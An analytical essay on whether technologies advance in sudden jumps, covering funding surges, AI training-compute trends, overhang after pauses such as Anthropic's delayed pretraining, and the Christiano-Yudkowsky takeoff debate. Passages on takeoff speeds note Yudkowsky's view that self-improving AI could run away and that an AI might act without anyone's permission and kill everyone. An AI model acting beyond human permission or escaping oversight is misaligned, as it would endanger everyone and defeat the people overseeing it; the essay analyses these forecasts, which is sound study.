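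A jump need not lead to faster growth. The Great Eastern, for instance, did not start a run of ever larger ships. The Pyramid of Djoser did start a burst of building, and within about a century Egypt's tallest pyramid stood 146.5 metres high. Nobody then built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, nearly four thousand years later.

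## How a rise in funding can look like a breakthrough

Progress can also speed up because people spend more on it, without any new invention. Suppose a technology improves by one step each time the total effort ever put into it doubles. After 30 years at one unit of effort a year, the total is 30 units, so the next step needs another 30. That would take 30 more years at the old rate, but it takes three at ten units a year. In the table below, each row is one step.

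| Total effort | Year reached at one unit a year | Year reached if effort rises to ten units a year in year 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 60 | 60 | 33 |
| 120 | 120 | 39 |
| 240 | 240 | 51 |

On a chart of progress against time, the technology seems to break through in year 30. The previous step took 15 years, so at that pace the next would come in year 45. It comes in year 33 instead, and those 12 years are enough to count as a moderate discontinuity in Grace's classification. But each unit of effort achieves no more than it would have without the extra funding.

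The burst then fades, because every doubling takes twice as much effort as the one before. In this example:

steps per year = yearly effort ÷ (0.69 × total effort so far)

If yearly effort stays the same, total effort keeps growing but progress slows. Steady progress requires yearly effort to grow by a constant percentage.

### Plotting progress against effort

One way to check for this is to plot progress against total effort instead of the date. If money alone caused the change, the break disappears, because the steps still come at 15, 30, 60 and 120 units. But if researchers had found a better method in year 30 and reached the next step in year 33 while still spending one unit a year, the break would appear on both charts. Total effort would have grown by only 10%, from 30 to 33 units, where the old pattern required a doubling.

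A learning curve is a chart of this kind, with cumulative production as the measure of effort. The cost of solar panels fell faster after 2001, by 11.4% a year instead of 8.9%, and the growth in solar capacity is enough to explain the change. The world's capacity grew from about one gigawatt in 2000 to about 100 in 2012, or 47% a year. At the usual learning rate of 20%, that growth implies a fall in cost of 11.6% a year.

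The data are rarely good enough for a clear test. Companies keep research budgets secret, and for older technologies nobody recorded them. The result also depends on where the count begins. If people in a neighbouring field had already done 270 units of useful work, the total in year 30 would be 300 units instead of 30. Three years at ten units a year would then add only 10% to the total, and the same history would look like a breakthrough.

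Crowding is another difficulty, because ten times as many researchers don't get ten times as much done. Some duplicate each other's work, and others have to wait for results. If useful effort grows only as the 0.7 power of yearly spending, ten times the money buys five times the effort, and the next step takes six years instead of the three it would take without crowding. On a chart of progress against spending, the technology would seem to be getting harder to improve, and a better method that arrived at the same time could go unnoticed.

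An invention may also attract investors by showing that a goal is within reach, without making each unit of effort more productive. The break then disappears when progress is plotted against effort, even though the money would never have come without the invention. It therefore helps to know why funding rose.

### Why the money arrives

Solar manufacturing got much of its funding because large groups of customers were close to buying, at first with the help of subsidies. This kind of funding depends on earlier progress, so a forecaster who knows what people would pay can predict it.

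During the Second World War, the American government feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, so it spent about $23 billion, in 2018 dollars, on the Manhattan Project to build a weapon that nobody had yet shown to be possible. Most of the money paid for factories to produce uranium and plutonium, not for research.

A rough calculation shows that money can't explain the jump in explosive power, although we can't plot power against effort properly because there are no good records of earlier spending. Even if power rose in direct proportion to total spending, which is a generous assumption given how slowly chemical explosives had improved, the 2,250-fold jump would fit only if all earlier research on explosives had cost about $10 million in 2018 dollars. That is far too little for a period that includes the invention of dynamite.

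The money mainly affected when the atomic bomb was built. With a tenth of the funding, the bomb would presumably have taken years longer, but it would still have been thousands of times as powerful as TNT.

Penicillin shows how a surge in funding can look like the invention of a drug. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but it attracted little money until a team at Oxford showed in 1940 and 1941 that it could cure infections. The United States then organised about twenty companies to produce it for the armed forces. American output rose from about 21 billion units in 1943 to nearly 1,700 billion in 1944 and about 6,800 billion in 1945. Anyone who saw only those figures would date the breakthrough to 1944, 16 years after Fleming's discovery.

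Some of the money went into better methods. Researchers found a more productive strain of the mould and a better liquid to grow it in, and companies learned to grow it in deep tanks instead of shallow bottles. The cost of a dose fell from about $20 in 1943 to about 55 cents in 1946. It fell by roughly a quarter to a third for each doubling of total output, depending on when in 1943 the count begins, which is a somewhat steeper learning curve than solar's.

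Penicillin's funding rose only partly for reasons outside the research, since the army would hardly have paid for a drug that didn't work. But the war determined how much money came and how fast.

A lack of money can delay a jump in the same way. The first transatlantic telegraph cable failed in 1858, and no replacement worked until 1866. Grace attributes the delay mostly to a lack of support. The American businessman Cyrus Field seems to have led all five attempts to lay a cable. He put in his own money and kept forming new companies when earlier ones failed. Grace suspects that Field alone may have brought fast transatlantic communication forward by years, without much changing the size of the jump.

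The Great Eastern is a different case because Brunel persuaded investors to pay for a single ship five times as heavy as any other. There's no sign that shipbuilders had learned to build five times as much ship for the same price. Little else was ready for a ship of that size. A boiler exploded on the maiden voyage, killing several of the crew. When a rock later tore an 83-foot gash in the outer hull, no dry dock in the United States was large enough for the repair. It was a long time before anyone built a larger ship, as one would expect if the money had paid for one ship and not for a better way to build them.

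It can be hard to tell whether a record came from more spending or a better method. The George Washington Bridge, which set a record for span, connects New York with New Jersey and was the busiest road bridge in the world in 2016, so the crossing was worth an unusual amount of money. But its designers also used a new theory of suspension bridges, which let them make the bridge much thinner for its length than usual and leave out the trusses that normally stiffened the roadway.

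### AlexNet and what followed

The usual measure of effort in AI is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The research group Epoch AI has estimated training compute for hundreds of models. The table shows five of the larger ones, with growth rates calculated from those estimates.

| Model | Date | Training compute (operations) | Average growth per year since the row above |
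|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (image recognition) | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | |
| GNMT (Google's translation system) | September 2016 | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 11-fold |
| GPT-3 (language model from OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.9-fold |
| GPT-4 (its successor) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.5-fold |
| Grok 4 (language model from xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.9-fold |

Training compute grew about a billionfold in under 13 years, or roughly fivefold a year. The rates for shorter periods depend on which models one includes, but compute did surge early on.

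People often date the boom in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, from AlexNet. A team at the University of Toronto entered it in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. The winner's error rate was 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. AlexNet won with 16%.

AlexNet's jump was smaller than its reputation suggests. The error rate fell ten points in one year, which would have taken about four years at the previous year's pace. Grace likewise reports that AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the previous trend, though that figure is shaky because the trend was very short.

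A rise in funding doesn't explain AlexNet's result. Training it took slightly less computation than training a Google model published two months earlier, and the team used two graphics cards made for video games. Funding rose afterwards, and for the next four years the compute used for the largest models grew about elevenfold a year, more than twice the long-run rate. AlexNet therefore looks like a modest advance in method that showed investors what was possible.

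Progress in the contest continued to depend on method as well as compute. Google's GoogLeNet won in 2014, narrowly beating Oxford's VGG. Epoch AI estimates that training GoogLeNet took about an eighth as much compute as training the main VGG model.

### How much of the growth is money

Since 2020, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year and the cost of training them 3.5-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of charts updated in November 2026. The computing power bought per dollar spent on AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in computing power per dollar (3.5 × 1.49) gives 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for roughly three-quarters of that growth and cheaper chips for the rest.

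Spending's share of the growth in compute is uncertain, though. In an older study of 45 leading models, Epoch AI counted the electricity and hardware wear for each training run and found that costs grew 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, spending would account for a little over half of a fivefold annual growth in compute. Price improvements also come in bursts. The computing power a dollar bought hardly changed until mid-2024, then about doubled as a new generation of Nvidia chips took over.

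Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 has come from running the chips for longer. This costs money too, because a company can't use the chips for anything else in the meantime.

These figures don't include better algorithms, which reduce the computation needed for a given result. A common estimate for language models is that the computation needed has halved about every eight months, which has the same effect as multiplying compute by 2.8 each year. Combining this estimate with the other figures gives a rough breakdown, again on a logarithmic scale so that the shares add up.

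| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| More spending on training | 3.5-fold | 47% |
| Cheaper computing | 1.4-fold | 14% |
| Better algorithms | 2.8-fold | 39% |
| All three together | 14-fold | 100% |

By this estimate, nearly half of the recent progress depended on AI companies increasing their training budgets. The true share is probably higher, because companies also spend heavily on the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

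A single training run is also becoming a poor measure of effort. The most expensive known run costs roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. That is about a doubling each year, well below the trend since 2020. Meanwhile, the AI company Anthropic's total spending on computing has grown fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that quarterly rate, Anthropic spends more on computing in a year than the whole Manhattan Project cost, even allowing for inflation since 2018.

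Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains why the largest runs have stopped growing so fast. A run bigger than Grok 4's would tie up most companies' chips for months, and they might have to split it between data centres, which is less efficient. Companies have also found they can get similar gains much more cheaply by training an existing model further, especially in reasoning.

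### Did reasoning models break the trend?

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a recent case to try the test on. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

On a chart against time, that is a clear change of pace. The break also appears on a chart against training compute. With compute growing fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. A tenfold increase used to go with a gain of about 9 points, and now goes with about 20.

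There was no obvious surge in funding at the time either. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The 2023 surge followed the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so it is another case of funding rising after a success. The faster progress since 2024 therefore looks more like the result of a better method than of increased funding.

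Reasoning models use much more computation each time they answer a question, and none of that counts as training compute. Some of their apparent gain comes from moving costs from the developer's training run to the user's bill. A fairer test would include spending on both answers and further training, but companies don't publish enough information to do this.

Even the training compute figures are less reliable than they look. When a developer discloses too little information, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For models whose compute is known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Plotting performance against them is partly circular, because a model that scores well for its size will appear to have used more compute than it did. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 also differ threefold between versions of its data, with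 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations in one and 2.1 × 10²⁶ in another.

Research effort will get harder to measure as AI systems do more of the research. Epoch AI reports that spending on the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use, which write and run software, has recently been doubling about every month, valued at the prices customers pay. This growth would not show up in the number of researchers or the size of the largest training run.

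### What a sudden change in funding could do

A surge of money would have less effect on AI than on a slow-moving field, because spending on AI is already growing so fast. If a government paid for a training run ten times as large as any other, the run would be about 17 months ahead of the trend in training compute. To be ten years ahead, the minimum for a moderate discontinuity, it would have to be nearly ten million times as large. There isn't enough money in the world for that, since investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI.

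A sudden end to spending growth would be much more noticeable. If budgets stopped growing and chips kept improving at 49% a year, a tenfold increase in training compute would take nearly six years instead of 17 months. On a chart against time, the technology would seem to have reached a natural limit, even if each unit of compute was as useful as before.

Milder versions of this slowdown are quite likely. The leading companies have been increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole, partly by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI points out that once they have most of the world's supply, the growth of their compute will depend on how fast manufacturers can expand that supply.

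### What happens when effort stops

The opposite worry is that a pause in effort could be followed by a jump. If a technology's inputs keep improving while work on the technology is held back, unused potential builds up, and people can exploit it all at once when the work resumes. People who discuss AI call this an overhang. One of the main arguments against a temporary ban on training more powerful models is that companies would have much better chips when the ban ended, and AI might then advance faster than society could adapt.

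The growth rates above give a rough idea of how large an overhang might be. If chips kept improving at 49% a year during a five-year ban, the same budget would then pay for a training run about seven times as large as before the ban. Training runs usually grow that much in 15 months, so cheaper chips alone would make up only a quarter of the lost time. Returning to the old trend would take a run about 3,100 times as large as before the ban, and so a budget more than 400 times as large.

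The overhang would be larger if companies kept buying chips during the ban to run their existing models. If new computing capacity continued to grow 2.5-fold a year, it would be nearly 100 times as large after five years. Using all of it for training would make up for almost three years of missed growth.

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for overhang in the history of other technologies. In an overhang, an outside cause such as a war or a ban pauses a clear trend, and rapid growth then brings the technology back to the old trend. Heninger went through several hundred charts from AI Impacts' own case studies and a Santa Fe Institute database of costs and production, but found no good example.

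The closest case was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other purposes, and apart from a new record in 1947 it rose little until 1963. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during and after the war, but private buyers had difficulty getting them until after the Boeing 707 airliner entered service in 1958. In 1963 a jet-propelled car broke the record, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years.

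Even this case fits imperfectly. The record never quite returned to its earlier trend, and progress soon stopped again. The war also ended 18 years before the first jet-powered record, so it can't explain most of the wait. For much of that time, people hoping to break the record were waiting for an engine they could buy, which resembles a hidden threshold more than a pause in effort. Heninger also says the record had little economic or military importance. The most expensive cars cost tens of millions of dollars at most, and somebody might have fitted a jet engine sooner if more had been at stake.

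On a chart, optical fibre looks more like this pattern, but its pause came from a technical difficulty rather than an outside cause. Particle accelerators also went through slow and fast periods, as each design reached its limits and a new one replaced it.

Heninger also considered bans that governments or scientists later lifted. Alcohol was illegal in the United States from 1920 to 1933, while brewing and distilling presumably kept improving abroad. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in cost, though Heninger couldn't find cost figures to check. In 1974 American scientists stopped all experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed the next year under strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than before the ban.

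In the discussion that followed, a reader proposed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a possible example of an overhang. The treaty stopped most battleship construction until it expired in 1936, and the American navy then grew enormously in the Second World War. Heninger found something like an overhang in the figures for the American navy, and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers, and the figures were too unreliable to test the idea. In any case, a country's total warship tonnage depends mainly on how much it chooses to spend on warships, so the American expansion is better evidence of the effect of a surge in funding than of an overhang.

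### Would AI be an exception?

Heninger concludes that overhang is uncommon and that AI progress would more likely resume at its old pace or a slower one after a ban. One reason is that governments seldom lift a ban completely, because the people who campaigned for it are still there and the industry that opposed it has become weaker. A ban also scares off investors and talented people. Investors might return quickly afterwards, but researchers who had started other careers would take longer to replace.

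One objection is that computing hardware, AI's main input, improves independently of any one AI developer. Chip makers don't need new AI models to make faster chips. AlexNet used better graphics cards whose development the video game industry had paid for, much as the aircraft industry had paid for jet engines. If AlexNet counts as a case of overhang, though, it suggests a modest effect, since it was only a few years ahead of the trend.

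Heninger replies that AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only market for some more specialised ones, so a ban would reduce demand for these chips and slow their improvement. But record-breaking cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, which improved whether or not anyone was trying to break the record.

How good this reply is depends on what the ban covers. If it stopped people from using AI, chip makers would lose most of their customers for AI chips. If it stopped only the training of more powerful models, people would still want to run the existing ones. Epoch AI notes that the leading AI companies don't use a large part of the world's AI compute, so demand might stay fairly high. The historical record is also weaker evidence than several hundred charts might suggest, because very few of those technologies went through a long pause with an outside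 cause, so there were few chances for an overhang to appear.

A much shorter pause is under way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) by at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives better security and alignment as the main reasons, and calls the delay very substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

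The effect on the technology itself may be tiny. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, whose model implies that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

The delay is so small because Anthropic's other research continues. At the usual rate of growth, training compute rises by about 20% in six weeks, and the company can use the time to improve its methods before the run begins. In the forecast, it makes up nearly all the lost time. This is a small overhang, but it doesn't contradict Heninger's results, because nobody has left the field and funding has continued. The three-day difference is only a forecast, and it may never be possible to check.

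Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming effects on the world, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays add up because the wait applies to every new model, whereas Anthropic can make up for a single late start. But even the 60-day wait would delay ASI by only about four months, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

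## What past technologies imply about sudden advances in AI

Estimates that a pause would delay AI by only days or weeks assume that AI improves in many small steps, which not everyone expects. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether AI would transform the world over decades, as the Industrial Revolution did, or within a few years or even hours. People on both sides have since used old technologies as evidence.

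Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed the training of AI from human feedback, made the best-known case for gradual change in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI, somebody can build a cruder one.
2. The cruder AI will be nearly as useful.
3. Anything that useful attracts investment, so companies will build the cruder AI as soon as they can.
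4. By the time extremely powerful AI arrives, slightly weaker AI will therefore have changed the world already, which leaves little room for a jump.

Christiano illustrates the third step with a funding example. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much to train an AI that could only transform the world, and to make enormous profits for those six months. He thinks this kind of reasoning has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Even so, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

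### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano also proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows 2.8% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year would require 100%.

A takeoff can be slow by this test and still be very quick. Suppose the growth rate itself rises by a constant factor x each year. In the borderline case, one year's growth equals that of the previous four years combined (measuring growth in logarithms, so that it adds up):

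1/x + 1/x² + 1/x³ + 1/x⁴ = 1

The solution is x ≈ 1.93. If growth rises by less than that factor each year, the takeoff counts as slow. But at a factor of 1.93, the world would take about five years to go from doubling every 25 years to doubling in a single year, which most people would call fast.

AI Impacts checked whether economic growth has ever sped up abruptly, by looking for times when world output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found two apparent examples, one between 4000 and 3000 BC. Estimates of world output for that time are very rough, so this is weak evidence either way.

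World output may also be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose people spend half their money on goods that AI can make cheaper and half on goods that it can't. If AI makes the first half ten times cheaper, the same basket costs 55% of what it did, so the same money buys 82% more. If AI makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, the same money buys only about 100% more. The two worlds would be very different, but their measured output would be similar.

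Yudkowsky's objection is more drastic. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a reply to the essay followed by a discussion, he expects economic growth to stay at around 5% a year until AI kills everyone. If he is right, nobody would see output double in four years, and output figures would give no warning.

### Cruder versions and thresholds of usefulness

Yudkowsky accepts that something cruder nearly always comes first, but he thinks it often does almost nothing. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. The first nuclear reactor was almost the same an hour before its reaction became self-sustaining, but it produced practically no power then.

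The nuclear reactor is Yudkowsky's best example because the mathematics is simple. Each neutron in a reactor produces k new neutrons on average. If k is 0.999, a thousand neutrons dwindle to almost none after 10,000 generations. If k is 1.001, they grow to about 22 million. Yudkowsky thinks a tiny improvement in the design of self-improving AI systems could likewise take them from hardly any progress to runaway progress.

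But Enrico Fermi's team, who built the reactor, knew in advance roughly which layer of uranium and graphite would start the chain reaction, because they measured the neutrons as they added each layer. They could predict this because each neutron leads to 1/(1 − k) neutrons in all (counting itself), which is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Someone who watched only the power output would have had no warning. If AI is like this, its contribution to AI research should speed the research up noticeably before any runaway growth begins.

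Christiano similarly argues that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replies that the gap could be five days rather than five years.

Human evolution is the example Yudkowsky and Christiano argue about most. Yudkowsky says chimpanzees have perhaps 95% of the brain machinery of humans but far less than 10% of the impact. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could easily miss a small change that would have made them much better at both. AI companies are trying to make AI useful, he argues, so they would make any such change early. AI Impacts' data support this view, since features of products jumped far more often than the performance that customers pay for.

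Yudkowsky thinks Christiano's answer misses what the example shows. Evolution adds only a few genes at a time, and it selected our ancestors for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, yet it produced a brain that could build nuclear reactors. He concludes that some fairly small change must produce very general ability, whether or not anyone is looking for it. Christiano's answer seems to greatly weaken the analogy, but it can't show that engineers will develop general ability gradually.

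The history of early aircraft supports both sides. The Flyer of 1903 was no use for carrying passengers or mail, so a crude aeroplane was clearly not "nearly as useful" as a good one. But aircraft then needed decades of gradual improvement before airlines replaced ocean liners. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, suggested that Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about which stage AI has reached. In his view, Yudkowsky thinks the AI equivalent of the first flight is still to come, while Christiano thinks it was AlexNet in 2012 and that AI is now going through the slow improvement that led from the first flight to commercial airlines.

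### Does investment leave less room for a jump?

Christiano attributes the Wright brothers' success to the fact that hardly anyone was competing with them. The first aeroplane was worth very little, so the industry was tiny, and two people could find something that everyone else had missed. When a discovery is worth a lot, more people look for it, and doing much better than they have usually takes a lot of work. He therefore expected AI progress to become smoother as the field grew.

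Yudkowsky also expects companies to invest heavily, but he doubts that money will prevent sudden jumps. He argues that research teams often stop benefiting from extra people beyond about fifty, and that one company may know how to combine ideas when others don't. He cites AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. It did far better than specialists had expected, even after the first AlphaFold had surprised them.

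In 2023 Christiano tried to turn the argument about money into a numerical test. If takeoff is slow, AI should be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. If it is fast, the explosion could start when AI's impact is anywhere between $10 million and $10 trillion a year. That range covers six tenfold steps, which he treated as equally likely. AI revenue had already passed through two of them, reaching about $1 billion without an explosion. Fast takeoff had implied a one-third chance of an explosion by then, so its absence moved the odds towards slow takeoff by a factor of 3/2. At $100 billion, still without an explosion, the factor would be 3.

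Another researcher replied that someone could believe in fast takeoff without accepting those odds. The translation industry alone was supposedly worth $60 billion a year, and people had known for decades that software could do some of the work, so a billion dollars of revenue was no surprise whatever one believed about takeoff. This objection is good while the sums are small but gets weaker as they grow, because fast takeoff requires that earlier AI systems don't transform the world first.

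### Base rates and new mechanisms

Rob Bensinger, another of Yudkowsky's colleagues, doubts that lists of old technologies have much bearing on AI. Suppose an alien had told someone in 1800 that completely new physics would one day produce a bomb able to destroy a city. Whether it could also destroy the Earth would depend on the physics, and the history of ship and building sizes would be almost no help in answering that. Bensinger thinks general intelligence is similar, except that there is already one example, humans, who took over the world. In his view, people who keep returning to the record of steam engines and telescopes are relying on what is true of most technologies when they have more specific evidence about this one.

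Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that base rates supply a starting estimate, which details can then change. If you know only that Alice is a real person with a home in the United States, the chance that she keeps a fake skeleton hidden there should seem lower than 10%. Learning that she loves Halloween should raise the estimate, and learning that she runs a haunted house every year should raise it a lot. Shah started from about 5% for a huge jump in AI and saw no detail that should move the figure much. "Entirely new physics" would be such a detail for a bomb, but he didn't see why the human brain was a different kind of thing from an artificial neural network.

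A 5% probability of a sudden advance is odds of 1 to 19. Evidence that is four times more likely to appear if the advance is coming than if it isn't would raise the probability to about 17%. To raise it to 50%, the evidence would have to be 19 times more likely.

AI Impacts and Sempere put the chance of a big jump at about 0.1% per year for technologies in general, or about 1% per decade, so Shah's 5% was not especially low. Shah thought Sempere's higher figure of 24% was plausible for a big jump at some point in a technology's history. But the dispute is about a jump at the particular point when AI reaches roughly human ability, and a much bigger jump than most of those Sempere counted.

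Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, objected that Bensinger's reasoning would also apply to the many startups that promise to revolutionise their industries, very few of which do. If not knowing the relevant facts is enough to make a huge jump more than 5% likely, each of those startups should have more than a 5% chance too. Karnofsky gave the example of the investor Peter Thiel, who has done very well financially. As far as Karnofsky knew, though, none of the companies Thiel had backed with grand plans for physical technologies had come close to achieving them.

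Someone in the same discussion imagined two physicists in 1870 arguing about whether explosives would ever suddenly become much more powerful. The Sun would have been good evidence that they could, because a chemical fire of that size could not have burned for nearly as long as the Sun has. A physicist could have known that a much stronger source of energy existed without knowing how it worked. In the argument about AI, the brain takes the place of the Sun, but nobody has an equivalent calculation showing that larger neural networks can't do what a brain does.

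Bensinger is surely right that understanding the mechanism would be a better guide than any base rate. But nobody understands intelligence well enough to settle the matter that way, so Shah's approach seems better for now.

### Jumps in use and the normal technology view

Some of the historical jumps are not evidence that AI will advance suddenly. In response to Sempere's example of petroleum, Shah argued that use jumps whenever a better technology replaces a worse one, so a jump in use is not evidence of a jump in ability. Nobody was trying to maximise petroleum use, so the example is relevant only if there was a jump in something like the ability to heat a home or travel a long way.

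Shah also predicted in 2021 that AI coding assistants would soon become hugely more popular, even though he expected progress in AI to be continuous. He was right, and *Technical primer*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026, describes AI companies whose agents write and run code, repair research systems and carry out experiments. Since Shah predicted this surge in use while believing in gradual progress, the surge can't count against that belief.

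In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that slow adoption will make AI's effects gradual whatever happens to its abilities. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they also call normal although both transformed the economy. They divide the spread of a technology into three stages. In a legal example from the review journal Jotwell, creating a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. On this view, most advances in generative AI so far have been inventions, and diffusion has a long way to go.

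In slides with the same title, Narayanan points to a big gap between models and products, and warns that testing a model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors for much the same reason. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no threshold of AI ability will lead to sudden impacts.

Yudkowsky agrees with much of this but draws the opposite conclusion. He says that designing a vaccine already takes as little as a day and the rest of the wait is bureaucracy, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change very little. Self-driving cars similarly need permission to use the roads. He therefore expects AI's economic effects to stay modest until an AI is powerful enough to act without anyone's permission. If he is right, slow diffusion undermines Christiano's doubling test without making AI safer.

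*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a milder objection. It accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies.

The argument from diffusion works as long as AI's effects depend on many people deciding to use it. That seems reasonable for law firms and hospitals, but much less so for AI research, where the company that builds a model can start using it the same day.

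### How pass-or-fail measures create jumps

Many measures of AI ability count successes, and such counts can jump while the ability behind them improves steadily. Suppose a job has many steps, the AI has the same small chance of a mistake at each one, and any mistake ruins the whole job. If e is the chance of a mistake and n the number of steps, then:

share of jobs finished = (1 − e)ⁿ

In the table, the error rate halves from each row to the next.

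| Chance of a mistake per step | 10-step jobs finished | 100-step jobs finished | Longest job finished at least half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | about 7 steps |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | about 14 steps |
| 2.5% | 78% | 8% | about 27 steps |
| 1.25% | 88% | 28% | about 55 steps |
| 0.63% | 94% | 53% | about 111 steps |
| 0.31% | 97% | 73% | about 221 steps |

The last column doubles steadily, but someone who tests the AI on 100-step jobs sees almost no progress at first. The AI's score then rises from 0.6% to 53% in three halvings of the error rate, which looks like a breakthrough.

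The evaluation group METR uses a measure like the one in the last column. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on various tasks, mostly in software, and then estimated the task length at which an AI model's chance of success dropped to half. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The trend is close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart, although many individual tasks went from impossible to easy during that period.

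Pass-or-fail measures are still valid. A client who pays for a finished animation has no use for half of one, so for that client the jump is real. The threshold model of adoption works the same way, with a buyer's reservation cost in place of a task's difficulty. But a sudden rise in successes is poor evidence that ability itself jumped.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, grades AI agents pass or fail on real freelance projects. An agent passes a project if its work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time passed 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

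That is a 16-fold rise in just over a year, but it may not have required a 16-fold improvement. In the model above, cutting the error rate by a factor of 4.2 lifts the score from 2.5% to 41.3%, whatever the number of steps. That is about two halvings, or one every six months, which is close to the pace Kwa and colleagues had already found for task lengths. Real projects vary a lot in difficulty, so the improvement was probably larger, but the score alone is no reason to think progress broke from its trend.

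In a more extreme case, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty.

Mathematics has changed the most. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record for a whole year was four. The 32 include the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem, which an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved in November 2026.

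The AI results astonished mathematicians. One contributor to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) had previously considered one of them "complete science fiction". But earlier models had shown weaker mathematical ability. As djbinder recalls, people were mocking AI models a few years ago for failing to multiply numbers reliably, and in mid-2025 models won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

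The way problems become "open" probably made the jump look bigger. An open problem is one that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, so the list contains nothing that was easy for them. An AI somewhat worse than the best mathematicians will solve almost none of these problems, however fast it is improving, but once it is somewhat better, it can solve many in a short time. The number of problems solved therefore shows that AI passed the best humans at this kind of work, but not that it did so suddenly.

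The number of failures matters too. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) discusses 372 results that OpenAI released on one day in October 2026. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. An earlier announcement had given a success rate of 45%, which shows how much such figures depend on the choice of problems.

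This was also a jump in ability with hardly any immediate use. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical implications of the October results, though he expects the ideas to lead to some eventually. The jump also fits Yudkowsky's point about usefulness rather well. An AI that can win a school contest is practically useless for settling famous problems, while one slightly better than the best mathematicians is far more useful.

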